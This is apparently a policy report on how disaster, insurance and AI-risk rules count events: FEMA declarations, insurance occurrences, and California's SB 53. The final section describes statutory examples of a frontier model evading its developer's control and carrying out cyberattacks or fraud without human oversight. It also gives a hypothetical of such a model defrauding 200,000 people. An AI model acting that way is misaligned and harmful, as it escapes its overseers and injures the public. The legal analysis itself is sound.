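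A formula is faster than an inspection and harder to dispute, but it can badly misestimate the damage. A weak hurricane that stops over a town can cause worse flooding than a stronger one that passes quickly. Repairs cost more in Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which have to import materials. If a state's costs exceeded its payment, NPR reported that the state would have to ask the President for more, while Duffy and Sloan say it would not be eligible. The minimum federal share would also fall from 75 to 50 per cent, although states that met performance targets could still receive up to 75. The council's examples are all measurements of sudden events. For drought, a formula could in principle use months without rain, but someone would have to choose when the count begins.

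### Refusals above the indicator

The administration could change the indicator without Congress, but many of the council's other proposals need legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). A House committee approved a bill with some similar reforms in September 2025, but the Senate had no matching bill as of May 2026. The published indicator has not risen to $2.99. Shortly before the council published its report, FEMA told the New York Times that it had already adjusted the threshold for inflation, but the October increase to $2.01 was only the usual annual adjustment of 3.4 per cent.

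Hamilton, now FEMA's administrator, told state officials that month to build up their reserves so that they could handle most disasters themselves (Williams, 2026, *FEMA Chief Tells States*). The President can leave more disasters to the states without changing the indicator, because he can refuse a state's request even when its damage exceeds it. In his second term, Trump has refused a larger share of requests than any president since 1989, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2026). He approved 80 per cent of requests from Republican governors and about 60 per cent from Democratic ones.

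E&E News' *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding* found a wider gap by comparing states where one party held the governorship and both Senate seats. Trump approved 89 per cent of requests from the Republican states and 23 per cent from the Democratic ones. Most of the refusals came after FEMA had confirmed that the damage met its threshold, which suggests that weaker requests don't fully explain the gap. Maryland, for example, asked twice for help with the May 2025 floods. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the President refused both times, although FEMA had assessed the damage at more than $33 million, nearly three times what the state needed to qualify.

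Illinois asked for federal aid after the August 2026 storms, which also hit Indiana. The state counted $27.6 million in damage, above its statewide threshold of $24.9 million. FEMA had assessed the public damage remotely, and Illinois asked it to send inspectors to confirm the figures. Only four of the eight counties in the request met their local thresholds, but the rules let a state include damage from smaller or less affected counties in its total. Indiana received its declaration on 25 August. Illinois received a refusal with no explanation, and its governor is appealing.

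## Disasters with no moment of impact: heat, Flint, COVID-19 and drought

Illinois had also asked for a major disaster declaration in July 1995, after a heat wave killed more than 700 people in Chicago in five days. The federal government refused, and no president has ever declared a major disaster for heat. A harm with no sudden impact can fall outside the disaster rules if the law doesn't cover its cause, if it has no clear start or end, or if FEMA doesn't count the kind of damage it does. Timing and the kind of damage have been the main obstacles for heat, while the main obstacle for the lead in Flint, Michigan's drinking water was its cause. The COVID-19 pandemic might have fallen outside the rules for all three reasons, yet every state received a declaration.

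### How FEMA measured the Chicago heat wave

The governor of Illinois made his request on 24 July 1995 and put the deaths at more than 450. The state identified $2.3 million in costs that might qualify for Public Assistance, according to GAO's *Extreme Heat* (2025). That was about 20 cents per resident. FEMA's informal indicator was then $1 per resident, so Illinois would have needed nearly $12 million in such costs to meet it.

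The indicator counts only public costs, so the deaths themselves added nothing to the $2.3 million. A heat wave may force a city to pay for more ambulances and body storage, but it leaves few roads or schools to rebuild. If costs had risen in proportion to deaths, Illinois would have reached the indicator only after about 3,600 people had died. Other federal agencies do put a dollar value on preventing a death. In 2024 the Department of Transportation used $13.7 million when it assessed safety rules. If FEMA used that figure, the value of two deaths would have exceeded the $24.9 million that Illinois needed after its storms in August 2026.

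A good reason not to add deaths in this way is that Public Assistance reimburses governments, so a state with many deaths and few expenses has little to claim. But a government may have spent little because it did little. Chicago issued its heat emergency warning only on the last day of the heat wave, and its cooling centres were not full. FEMA officials told GAO that cooling centres, bottled water, generators and door-to-door checks could all qualify as emergency costs. A city that paid for all of these would come closer to meeting the indicator than a city that did nothing and had more deaths.

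Deaths count for more in Individual Assistance, which can pay for funerals and counselling. But Verchick explains in *Killer Heat* that the two principal factors are still uninsured property losses and the state's ability to pay. Heat deaths are also hard to count before the usual 30-day deadline for a request. A death from heat can look like an ordinary heart attack, and health officials told GAO that a full count can take a year or more.

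### California's heat dome and Arizona's summers

California's request in October 2022 concerned a "heat dome", a mass of hot air trapped over the state for ten days from 31 August. Six wildfires burned during that time. The state later estimated that the heat had killed 395 people. FEMA refused the request and a later appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Declarations for Extreme Heat* (2024) quotes FEMA's explanation that its practice is to assess "discrete events and impacts, not seasonal or general atmospheric conditions".

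The refusal is weak evidence of how FEMA would treat a heat wave on its own. GAO reports that all the damage the officials assessed came from the fires, and that California presented no separate losses from heat. FEMA says it therefore never considered this a request about heat.

Verchick, a law professor, objects that hurricanes are seasonal too, and that meteorologists can identify a heat dome as a distinct event. The objection is persuasive for California, where ten days of record temperatures were no harder to date than the days of repeated storms that FEMA combined into one incident in Indiana.

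It is less persuasive for Arizona. In the summer of 2023 the state had 31 consecutive days of excessive heat warnings, and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, recorded 645 heat-related deaths that year. *In the Hot Seat* (Hartnett and Constible, 2025) reports that fewer than half of the county's heat deaths in 2024 happened on the most extreme days. An incident period covering only those days would leave out most of the deaths, and extending it to the whole summer would describe a season, which FEMA says it does not assess.

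FEMA has provided relief during a heat wave when it followed a hurricane. In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl cut off power to more than a million people in Houston for over a week, during a heat wave. Because the hurricane was already a declared disaster, FEMA distributed several million litres of water and confirmed that the cost of cooling centres could qualify for reimbursement. The hurricane provided a start date and damaged infrastructure, which heat alone usually lacks.

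### The campaign to add heat to the law

The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as any natural catastrophe that does enough damage, or any fire, flood or explosion "regardless of cause". Its examples of natural catastrophes include hurricanes, snowstorms and drought, but not heat. The word "including" before the list suggests that other catastrophes can qualify.

In June 2024, 31 environmental, labour and health groups petitioned FEMA to add extreme heat and wildfire smoke to its definition of a major disaster. Fourteen state attorneys general and 24 local officials later supported them. FEMA had told Congress in 2023 that the law needed no change, and it replied to the petition that nothing in the law rules out a declaration for heat, as Scientific American reported. But a senior FEMA official told GAO that the agency was unlikely to recommend a declaration except in extraordinary circumstances,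 because heat had done little damage to infrastructure and had not overwhelmed any state.

Members of Congress have proposed three main changes, each of which would affect a different part of the rule.

| Bill | Main change | Part of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Heat Emergency Act | Add heat to the examples of a major disaster | Cause |
| Extreme Weather and Heat Response Modernization Act | Make FEMA review how it sets incident periods and write new rules | Dates |
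| Heat Management Assistance Grant Act | Create grants for heat that don't depend on a major disaster declaration | Measure |

None of the three had passed by the end of 2025. The latest version of the first, the *Extreme Heat Emergency Act of 2025* (2025), was still in committee in June 2026.

The first bill has received the most attention, but it would only add a word to the list of causes, and FEMA says that list is not an obstacle. Verchick supports a similar change to FEMA's regulations because it might encourage states to apply and lead FEMA to write guidance. Encouragement could matter, since states rarely apply. Officials in Washington, Texas and Arizona told GAO that they had not requested a declaration despite recent heat waves. Officials in two of the three states blamed the cost threshold, which neither change would lower. Washington would have needed $14 million in eligible costs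 and Texas $54 million.

The second bill addresses the problem in Arizona more directly. According to *Extreme Weather and Heat Response Modernization Act*, from Rep. Titus's office, a panel of emergency managers would review the method for choosing incident dates, and FEMA would have to put the panel's recommendations into regulations. The third bill comes closest to measuring deaths. Its 2024 version would require a state applying for a grant to estimate how many people the heat might kill, based on earlier heat waves.

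FEMA can already give aid for a snowstorm that does little physical damage, if the snowfall is at or near a record and overwhelms the state's ability to respond. The aid pays for work such as clearing roads and rescuing drivers. Verchick proposes a similar index for heat, perhaps based on how far temperatures depart from historical records. This would suit Seattle, which reached 108°F in 2021, when fewer than half of its homes had air conditioning. It would do less for Phoenix, where many people die from heat on days that are ordinary for the time of year.

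### Flint and the slow flood

In April 2014 Flint, a city of about 100,000 people, switched its water supply from Lake Huron to the Flint River. Officials failed to add the treatment that stops pipes from corroding, and lead from the pipes contaminated the drinking water. The city supplied this water for 17 months.

In January 2016 Michigan's governor, Rick Snyder, asked for about $96 million in federal aid for Flint, or $960 per resident, according to Berg's *When a Disaster is Not a “Disaster” and Why That Title Matters*. President Obama declared an emergency, which allowed $5 million of aid, or about $50 per resident, but refused to declare a major disaster. The State of Michigan's *President Obama grants Gov. Rick Snyder's request for emergency declaration in Flint* (2016) reports that he refused because major disaster aid is available only for natural events, fires, floods or explosions.

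The request was refused because human decisions had put lead in the water. Timing was not the obstacle, since the harm had an identifiable start when the city changed its water source. The amount of damage was not the obstacle either. Michigan needed roughly $14 million in public costs to meet the indicator that year, so a sixth of the $96 million would have been enough if it had qualified.

Snyder appealed four days later. In the State of Michigan's *Gov. Rick Snyder appeals denial of federal major disaster declaration for Flint* (2016), he compares the contamination to a flood because the water had damaged the city's infrastructure over a long period and in ways people could not immediately detect. The comparison was clever because a flood can qualify as a major disaster whatever its cause, even if careless engineers let a dam burst.

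The argument is much stronger on the damage than on the cause. Corroded pipes and years of repairs do resemble the aftermath of a flood, but a flood covers normally dry ground, and Flint's water was in the pipes meant to carry it. The statute lists kinds of event, not kinds of damage, so a harm doesn't qualify just because its effects resemble those of a listed event. FEMA rejected the appeal within two days. Michigan Public reported that in March FEMA also refused a narrower request for household aid and work to reduce future damage.

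Berg contrasts Flint with the 2013 explosion at a Texas fertiliser plant, which killed 15 people. It was an industrial accident rather than a natural catastrophe, but explosions are on the list of qualifying causes, and Texas won a major disaster declaration on appeal. The list therefore favours sudden accidents over slow ones, and a factory that leaks poison for years probably can't qualify.

Congress narrowed the definition of a major disaster in 1988. A 1948 law had let the President give relief after a flood, fire, hurricane, earthquake "or other catastrophe", with no requirement that it be natural. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance for Public Health Incidents* (2024) notes that an accident involving a chlorine barge led to major disaster declarations in Louisiana and Mississippi in 1962. Flint would have had a stronger case under the earlier wording.

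Emergency declarations still aren't limited to a list of causes. The President can declare an emergency whenever states need federal help to save lives or protect property, health and safety. This has allowed aid for several slow harms, including salt water in Louisiana's drinking supply and rotting seaweed in the US Virgin Islands. But emergency aid can't pay for permanent repairs such as new pipes, and the President can exceed $5 million only if there is a continuing and immediate risk. By mid-March 2016 FEMA had supplied Flint with filters and more than two million litres of water, or about 20 litres per resident. Congress provided $100 million for the city's water system that December, 11 months after Snyder's request.

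An emergency declaration might have suited Chicago better. The $2.3 million in costs that Illinois identified in 1995 was far below the major disaster indicator but within the $5 million limit. GAO found that no state has ever asked for an emergency declaration for heat.

### Why COVID-19 qualified

President Trump declared a nationwide emergency for COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. He then approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states, the first for an infectious disease. New York's came first, on 20 March. Wyoming's came last, on 11 April, before the state had reported any deaths from the virus.

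The incident period ran from 20 January 2020 to 11 May 2023, more than twice as long as Flint's residents had drunk the untreated water. FEMA can evidently assign dates to a harm that lasts for years. It paid for medical care, vaccination, protective equipment and funerals, even though the virus had not damaged buildings or roads. Verchick puts the total at more than $109 billion, or over $300 for every person in the country. With costs that large, the pandemic could meet a measure based on spending.

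COVID-19 differed legally from Flint in its cause. The Stafford Act does not list infectious disease among its examples of natural catastrophes, but a virus can be one in the ordinary sense of the words, while a failure to treat water cannot. This distinction is not secure, because scientists and governments still dispute whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. If it escaped from a laboratory, human error caused the pandemic too. Trump approved the declarations without waiting for the dispute to be resolved.

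The President's discretion probably mattered as much as the definition. Verchick knows of no legal challenge to the COVID-19 declarations and thinks one would probably have failed, since the act protects discretionary decisions from lawsuits. Every state was receiving aid, so none had much reason to object. Flint was one city asking for an exception that other cities with old lead pipes might also have wanted. Wyoming's declaration came before any deaths there, which shows that the President can act on expected harm when the danger is obvious enough.

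The pandemic makes it harder to defend a blanket refusal to help with heat. A heat wave is natural, usually has clearer dates than an epidemic, and can also kill many people without damaging property. The remaining difference is that states spent heavily on the pandemic and could show FEMA the cost, while no state has yet shown that its spending on a heat wave exceeded the indicator.

### The Agriculture Department's drought test

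Drought is on the Stafford Act's list even though it develops more slowly than a heat wave. Being listed has not guaranteed aid. In the summer of 1980, when heat killed about 400 people in Missouri in 18 days, the governor twice asked for a major disaster declaration for heat and drought, and the Carter administration refused both times.

Farmers usually depend on a separate designation by the Secretary of Agriculture, which gives them access to low-interest emergency loans. The original test required a county to have lost at least 30 per cent of a normal year's production of at least one crop. A county that lost 25 per cent of every crop would therefore fail a test that a county losing only 30 per cent of its oats could meet. Officials also had to wait until they could estimate the loss.

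In 2012 the department added a faster route that uses the US Drought Monitor, a weekly map that grades conditions from D0 (abnormally dry) to D4 (exceptional drought). A county qualifies almost automatically if it spends eight consecutive weeks of the growing season in severe drought (D2) or reaches extreme drought (D3) at any time in the season. Neighbouring counties also become eligible, which avoids some of the arbitrary effects of borders in FEMA's state totals.

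This threshold is event-based, but a length of time takes the place of a sudden event. A county can qualify without anyone deciding on which day the drought began or proving that dry soil caused a particular farmer's loss. The experts who draw the map combine measurements such as rainfall, soil moisture and river flow, and the department counts the weeks. In 2012 it designated more than 2,000 counties, about two-thirds of the national total.

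The test's aggregation rule can still exclude serious harm. If a county spends seven weeks at D2, improves to D1 for a week and then returns to D2 for another seven, it has had 14 weeks of severe drought but never eight in a row. Unless it reaches D3, it must qualify through its crop losses. The map also measures dryness rather than damage, so a county with good irrigation could qualify while its harvest is normal. Designating such a county costs fairly little, because designation gives farmers access to loans they must repay, and each applicant still has to show a loss.

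The department also pays ranchers for animals killed by the weather, and Verchick notes that it raised those payments after heat waves in the Midwest in 2023. Cattle have a market price, so their deaths are easy to count as financial loss.

A similar test for heat could use HeatRisk, the National Weather Service's daily index of heat danger, which runs from 0 to 4. One day at level 3 would be too low a threshold, since GAO found that 97 per cent of counties in the contiguous United States had a forecast that high at least once between 2018 and 2024. A rule could instead require a set number of days at level 3, which would suit places with long, dangerous summers. Zapata County in Texas, for example, had 92 days at level 3 or above in 2023. Or the rule could require a shorter spell at level 4, which would suit a brief heat dome in Seattle.

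Such a rule would have to deal with places where dangerous heat returns every year. The Drought Monitor compares each place with its own history, and D2 roughly corresponds to the driest tenth of past conditions, so a desert is not permanently in drought. A heat rule that worked the same way would give Phoenix aid only in unusual summers. If the rule instead used a fixed number of hot days, some counties would qualify almost every year, and the aid would become a regular subsidy. HeatRisk is still experimental and takes no account of power cuts, though a Houston official told GAO that residents begin to suffer within two or three days of losing electricity.

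## How insurance law decides whether losses are one event or many

Insurers have to decide which losses belong to the same event much more often than FEMA does. Many commercial policies apply a deductible and a limit to each "occurrence", the usual American term for an insured event. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays, so it works as an event-based threshold. The limit is the most the insurer will pay for one occurrence, much like the Price-Anderson Act's cap for each nuclear incident. Insurers use the deductible to avoid small claims and the limit to calculate how much a single fire or storm could cost them.

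The number of occurrences can greatly change how much an insurer pays, as Rose and Leffler (2006) explain in *Maximizing Coverage Under the 'Cause Test'*. For example, a faulty product might leave its manufacturer with 100 losses of $1 million each, under a policy with a $5 million deductible and a $50 million limit, both per occurrence. If the losses are one occurrence, the manufacturer pays the first $5 million, the insurer pays the next $50 million, and the manufacturer pays the remaining $45 million. If they are 100 occurrences, the insurer pays nothing because each loss is smaller than the deductible.

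The table also covers the case where the losses count as two occurrences of 50 losses each, and a version of the policy with a much smaller deductible. The figures are for a policy with no annual limit on total payments.

| Occurrences | Insurer pays, with a $5 million deductible | Insurer pays, with a $100,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $90 million | $99.8 million |
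| 100 | Nothing | $90 million |

A manufacturer with the large deductible would therefore argue against 100 occurrences, while one with the small deductible would much prefer 100 occurrences to one. Insurers' preferences also switch with the size of the deductible. Claims Journal (2005) observed that the sizes of the deductible and the limit, and the insolvency of an insurer, all seem to affect how courts count occurrences.

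### Counting by cause or by effect

American courts use two main tests to decide how many events, or "occurrences", a loss involves. Under the cause test, they count the causes of the damage, and under the effects test, they count the resulting injuries or claims. Most states use the cause test, according to *Variations on a Theme* by IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works. IRMI's *Is an Occurrence the Bodily Injury or Property Damage* gives an example in which two dozen motorists' vehicles are damaged. Most courts would count one occurrence, but a court using the effects test could count 24.

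The cause test is hard to apply because every injury has a chain of causes and the court must choose one. In a case decided by Pennsylvania's highest court in 2007, a man had shot six people, and the victims' side accused his parents of negligently failing to take away his gun. Because the parents were the insured, the court looked at their negligence and counted one occurrence. In 2024, a Michigan court accepted a school district's argument that each bullet that injured someone in a school shooting was a separate occurrence. Law360's *Mich. Ruling Offers View On 'Occurrence' Coverage Definition* reports that this could raise the district's cover from $5 million to $55 million, for 11 victims. The court found the policy's definition ambiguous, and courts usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

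Coverage Opinions, a newsletter on insurance law, finds that courts using the cause test often count several occurrences, even though insurers tend to cite the test when arguing for only one. The COVID-19 pandemic also raised the question of how to count occurrences for businesses with many locations. A restaurant chain's losses might count as one occurrence caused by the spread of the virus, one for each government closure order, or one for each restaurant. The law firm Reed Smith's *Occurrences in COVID-19 Business Interruption Litigation* notes that the count affects both the deductibles and the point at which further layers of insurance start to pay.

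### The hours clause

The causes of storms are even harder to separate, so insurers often group storm losses by time. An "hours clause" counts all the losses from a storm within a fixed period as one event. The period is commonly 72 hours for wind and 168 hours for some other hazards, such as floods. These clauses are especially important in reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy. The insurer can often choose when a period starts, but the periods can't overlap.

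For example, an insurer might have reinsurance that covers losses above $80 million per event. Suppose a storm costs it $30 million a day for five days. With a 72-hour clause, the insurer can group three days of losses, totaling $90 million, into one event and recover $10 million. It recovers nothing for the other two days, because their $60 million in losses is below the threshold. With a 168-hour clause, all five days would count as one event, and the insurer would recover $70 million of its $150 million loss.

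A 72-hour limit makes the number of events predictable, but it excludes most slow-onset harm. If a drought dries out clay soil and cracks the walls of houses, the damage might cost $1 million a day for six months. The total would be about $180 million, but losses in any 72-hour period would not exceed $3 million. The EPA's 24-hour rule for chemical spills has the same effect on a steady leak.

### One attack or two at the World Trade Center

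In July 2001 companies run by the developer Larry Silverstein took a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center and insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. On 11 September hijackers flew two planes into the towers, causing damage that far exceeded that sum. His companies could recover up to $3.5 billion if the attack counted as one occurrence, or up to $7 billion if it counted as two.

About two dozen insurers shared the cover, and only one had issued its final policy by the day of the attack. The others had made temporary agreements, so the courts first had to determine what wording each had accepted. According to the appeal ruling in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (Walker, 2003), Silverstein's broker had sent insurers its own draft, the WilProp form, which treated all losses from "one cause or ... one series of similar causes" as one occurrence,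 "irrespective of the period of time or area". The insurer Travelers had offered a different form, which did not define "occurrence".

The appeals court ruled in 2003 that the attack was one occurrence under the WilProp definition. The ruling settled the question for three insurers, which held only about 3 per cent of the cover, according to *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003). Where "occurrence" was not defined, the court considered the word ambiguous and left a jury to decide what the parties had meant.

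Two juries then returned verdicts in 2004. The first found that all but three of the insurers before it had agreed to the WilProp form, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Insurance Coverage Observer* (2007), so those that had agreed owed payment for one occurrence. The second jury considered nine insurers not bound by that form and found two occurrences. An appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006. Silverstein was entitled to about $4.6 billion, according to Claims Journal (2006), which suggests that the second occurrence added about $1.1 billion to what he could recover.

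The attack could reasonably be counted as one occurrence or two. One group had planned and coordinated it, but two planes had hit two buildings about 17 minutes apart. Insurers paid different amounts for the same attack because they had accepted different wording. The WilProp definition was broad enough to protect a landlord from paying a separate deductible for each of many related losses, but after two enormous losses it cost Silverstein a second payment. The definition was clear enough that once the courts knew an insurer had accepted it, they didn't need a jury to count the occurrences.

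### Adding up attacks over a year

After 11 September, insurance against terrorism almost disappeared. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from very costly attacks. The act sets one threshold for each attack and another for the whole year.

The Secretary of the Treasury must first certify an attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Treasury Secretary can't certify it unless insured property and casualty losses exceed $5 million. The government then pays only if losses from all certified acts in a calendar year exceed $200 million, known as the programme trigger.

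Three certified attacks that each cost insurers $80 million would total $240 million and meet the yearly threshold together, although none would meet it alone. If the third happened the following January instead of in December, the first year's total would be $160 million and the government would pay nothing. Fifty attacks that each cost $4 million would total $200 million, but the government would again pay nothing because the Treasury couldn't certify any of them.

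Each insurer also has a deductible, equal to 20 per cent of the premiums it earned in the previous year from the types of insurance the act covers. The government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above that amount. An insurer with $500 million in such premiums would have a $100 million deductible. If it bore the whole $240 million from the three attacks, it would receive 80 per cent of $140 million, or $112 million. An insurer of the same size that lost only $80 million would receive nothing.

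FEMA could use a similar design for repeated storms. Wisconsin's three hypothetical storms of $5 million each would count together if each passed a low minimum and the state had to meet the per capita indicator only once a year. A calendar year would still separate a December storm from a January one, but a rolling 12-month period would avoid this. The design wouldn't help with heat deaths, because it still measures losses in money.

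The Treasury has never certified an attack. It did not certify the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013, in which two bombs killed three people and injured more than 260. The insured losses that count under the act appear to have been below $5 million. Most of the harm was to people rather than buildings, and the act doesn't cover health or life insurance, so the victims' hospital bills could add very little to the total.

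Certification could have hurt some businesses near the finish line. Companies that decline terrorism insurance often have policies that exclude losses from certified acts. Because the Treasury didn't certify the bombing, those exclusions didn't apply, and the companies could claim under their ordinary cover. Certification can therefore help insurers recover money while leaving some of their customers with less, whereas a finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence is meant to help claimants.

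The act expires at the end of 2027, and both houses of Congress have voted to extend it to 2034. The House bill, which passed by 373 to 15 in June 2026, would raise the minimum for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The Treasury would also have to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider certification, so businesses would know a decision was pending, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*.

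The Senate passed a different bill on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). It is a simple extension without the House's changes to certification. House leaders listed the Senate bill for a vote on 8 December (Newsroom America, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*, 2026). If the House accepts it unchanged, the minimum will remain $5 million.

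Congress has reason to move before the deadline. The act briefly lapsed in December 2014, and exclusions that insurers had prepared took effect automatically. Senator Crapo's office says policyholders across the country lost terrorism cover immediately and without notice.

### Asbestos and the search for the right year

Asbestos disease, unlike an attack, has no single date that determines which year's policy applies. A typical liability policy lasts a year and covers injuries that happen during that year, but a worker may breathe asbestos dust for 15 years and fall ill decades later. Insurers argued over whether the injury happened when the worker breathed the dust, while the fibres lay in the lungs, or when a doctor diagnosed the disease.

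In 1981 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* that the injury happened throughout the period from the first exposure to the appearance of the disease, so every policy in force during that period could apply. The court let Keene, an asbestos manufacturer, choose one of those policies to pay a claim in full, up to its limit. The chosen insurer could then seek contributions from the others. Many other courts also treat the injury as happening over the whole period but make each insurer pay only a share. In 1994 New Jersey's highest court based the shares on both the length of each policy and the size of its limit.

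The choice between these methods matters most when each policy has a deductible. Suppose a worker first breathed the dust in 1960, was diagnosed in 1989 and won $600,000 from the manufacturer. Divided equally over 30 years, the claim is $20,000 a year. If each year's policy has a $50,000 deductible, and the court applies it in full every year, no insurer pays anything. Under *Keene*, the manufacturer could choose one policy and recover $550,000. Spreading a slow-onset harm over time can therefore leave every year's share below the threshold, even when the policies cover the harm.

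Courts must also decide whether thousands of workers' illnesses are one occurrence or thousands. The law firm Simpson Thacher cites a 1975 product liability decision, not involving asbestos, that treated a company's manufacturing decision and failure to warn as a single cause of many customers' losses. An asbestos manufacturer could use the same reasoning to group all its claims. New York's courts look for the event that made the policyholder liable, which tends to separate the claims. Murray (2009) discusses this approach in *The Law of Describing Accidents*.

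General Electric lost an asbestos insurance case in New York in 2007. It faced hundreds of thousands of claims from people exposed to asbestos in its turbines, and it wanted to use "excess" policies that paid only above $5 million per occurrence. The state's highest court decided that each person's exposure was a separate occurrence, because people had breathed the dust at different times and places. No individual claim came close to $5 million, so the excess insurers didn't have to pay, however large the total became.

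Courts have been more willing to combine damage from a single leak. Simpson Thacher also cites a 1999 decision in which Rhode Island's highest court treated contamination that seeped out for an unknown number of years as one occurrence. The court relied on the idea of "continuous or repeated exposure to conditions", which insurers added to their standard definition of an occurrence in 1973. By this reasoning, a pipe that leaked for five years and killed one person a month could count as one occurrence with 60 deaths.

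By the time of that decision, insurers had withdrawn much of this cover from new policies. In the early 1970s they began to exclude pollution unless its release was "sudden and accidental". Policyholders argued in court that "sudden" could mean unexpected, and some judges agreed. In 1986 the industry introduced a standard exclusion for nearly all pollution, whether sudden or slow, and by then many insurers were also excluding asbestos. Courts couldn't make insurers cover slow-onset harm in new policies, even when they ordered payment for it under old ones.

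## California's single-incident rule and other AI thresholds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law limits catastrophic risk to harm from a "single incident" but doesn't define "incident". This could lead to the kind of dispute that followed the attack on the World Trade Center, when a jury had to decide how many occurrences the attack was under insurance policies that didn't define "occurrence".

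### The definition of catastrophic risk

The text reproduced by AGORA defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things.

The dead and the injured appear to count together, and the total must exceed 50, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. The definition has no equivalent of the NRC's 30-day limit, so deaths that come years later could count if they all result from the same incident. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share prices doesn't count. The $1 billion figure doesn't rise with inflation, so it will become easier to meet, as the NRC's 1968 figures have.

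The list covers a model that gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Because of the oversight condition, a model that a hacker directs step by step through an attack on a power grid has probably not done anything on the list, however many people die.

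The rule excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

Under SB 53, the developer has to judge for itself whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". The law doesn't specify how likely the risk must be, unlike HSE's limit for industrial accidents.

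### What the definition controls

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term determines what they cover. The duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

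SB 53 requires a developer that identifies a risk of 60 deaths in one attack to address it in its framework, but doesn't require the developer to plan for 60 deaths it expects across 60 unrelated incidents.

The definition also limits whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Only staff whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents qualify, and late amendments removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that these amendments weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. An engineer worried about many small harms would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

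SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for the harm itself. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company large enough to need a framework. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but meeting the threshold, unlike a finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, doesn't make their case easier.

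### How the wording changed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The June 2024 version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had an explicit aggregation rule for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The table compares that version with later ones.

| Version | Harm required | Wording on aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Mass casualties from a weapon, or $500 million in damage | For cyberattacks, "a single incident or multiple related incidents" |
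| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | For cyberattacks, "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "single incident" |

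The final text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) did not require any kind of harm to come from a single incident. If a model had carried out a series of attacks on ten power companies and done $60 million of damage to each, the total of $600 million would have exceeded the threshold. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which left room for harms its drafters had not thought of.

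In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Nothing in the message explains why the wording later changed. Newsom then appointed a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the July 2025 draft, which let losses from one "scheme, or course of conduct" count together. By September the legislature had removed that phrase and halved the number of casualties required. The lower number brings in smaller disasters, but removing the phrase excludes some larger harms that consist of many separate acts.

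Suppose a model runs a fraud without human oversight and steals $6,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. Under the July draft, this would clearly have been a scheme. Under the final law, someone would have to argue that the 200,000 thefts were one incident. An American court that used the cause test from insurance law might agree, because the thefts had a common cause. But the developer could reply that legislators had deleted the words that covered a long fraud, and courts often take such deletions seriously.

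The legislature narrowed the list of acts at the same time. The July list included assisting in a cyberattack and crimes committed with "limited" human intervention. The final list requires the model to carry out the attack or crime itself, with no meaningful oversight.

Legislators gave no reason for choosing "single incident" when the bill returned to committee on 11 September 2025. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written for that hearing, says amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It mentions changes to "various definitions" but doesn't discuss the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct". In the objections it quotes, business groups opposed the focus on large companies, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the fines, but didn't mention how to count incidents.

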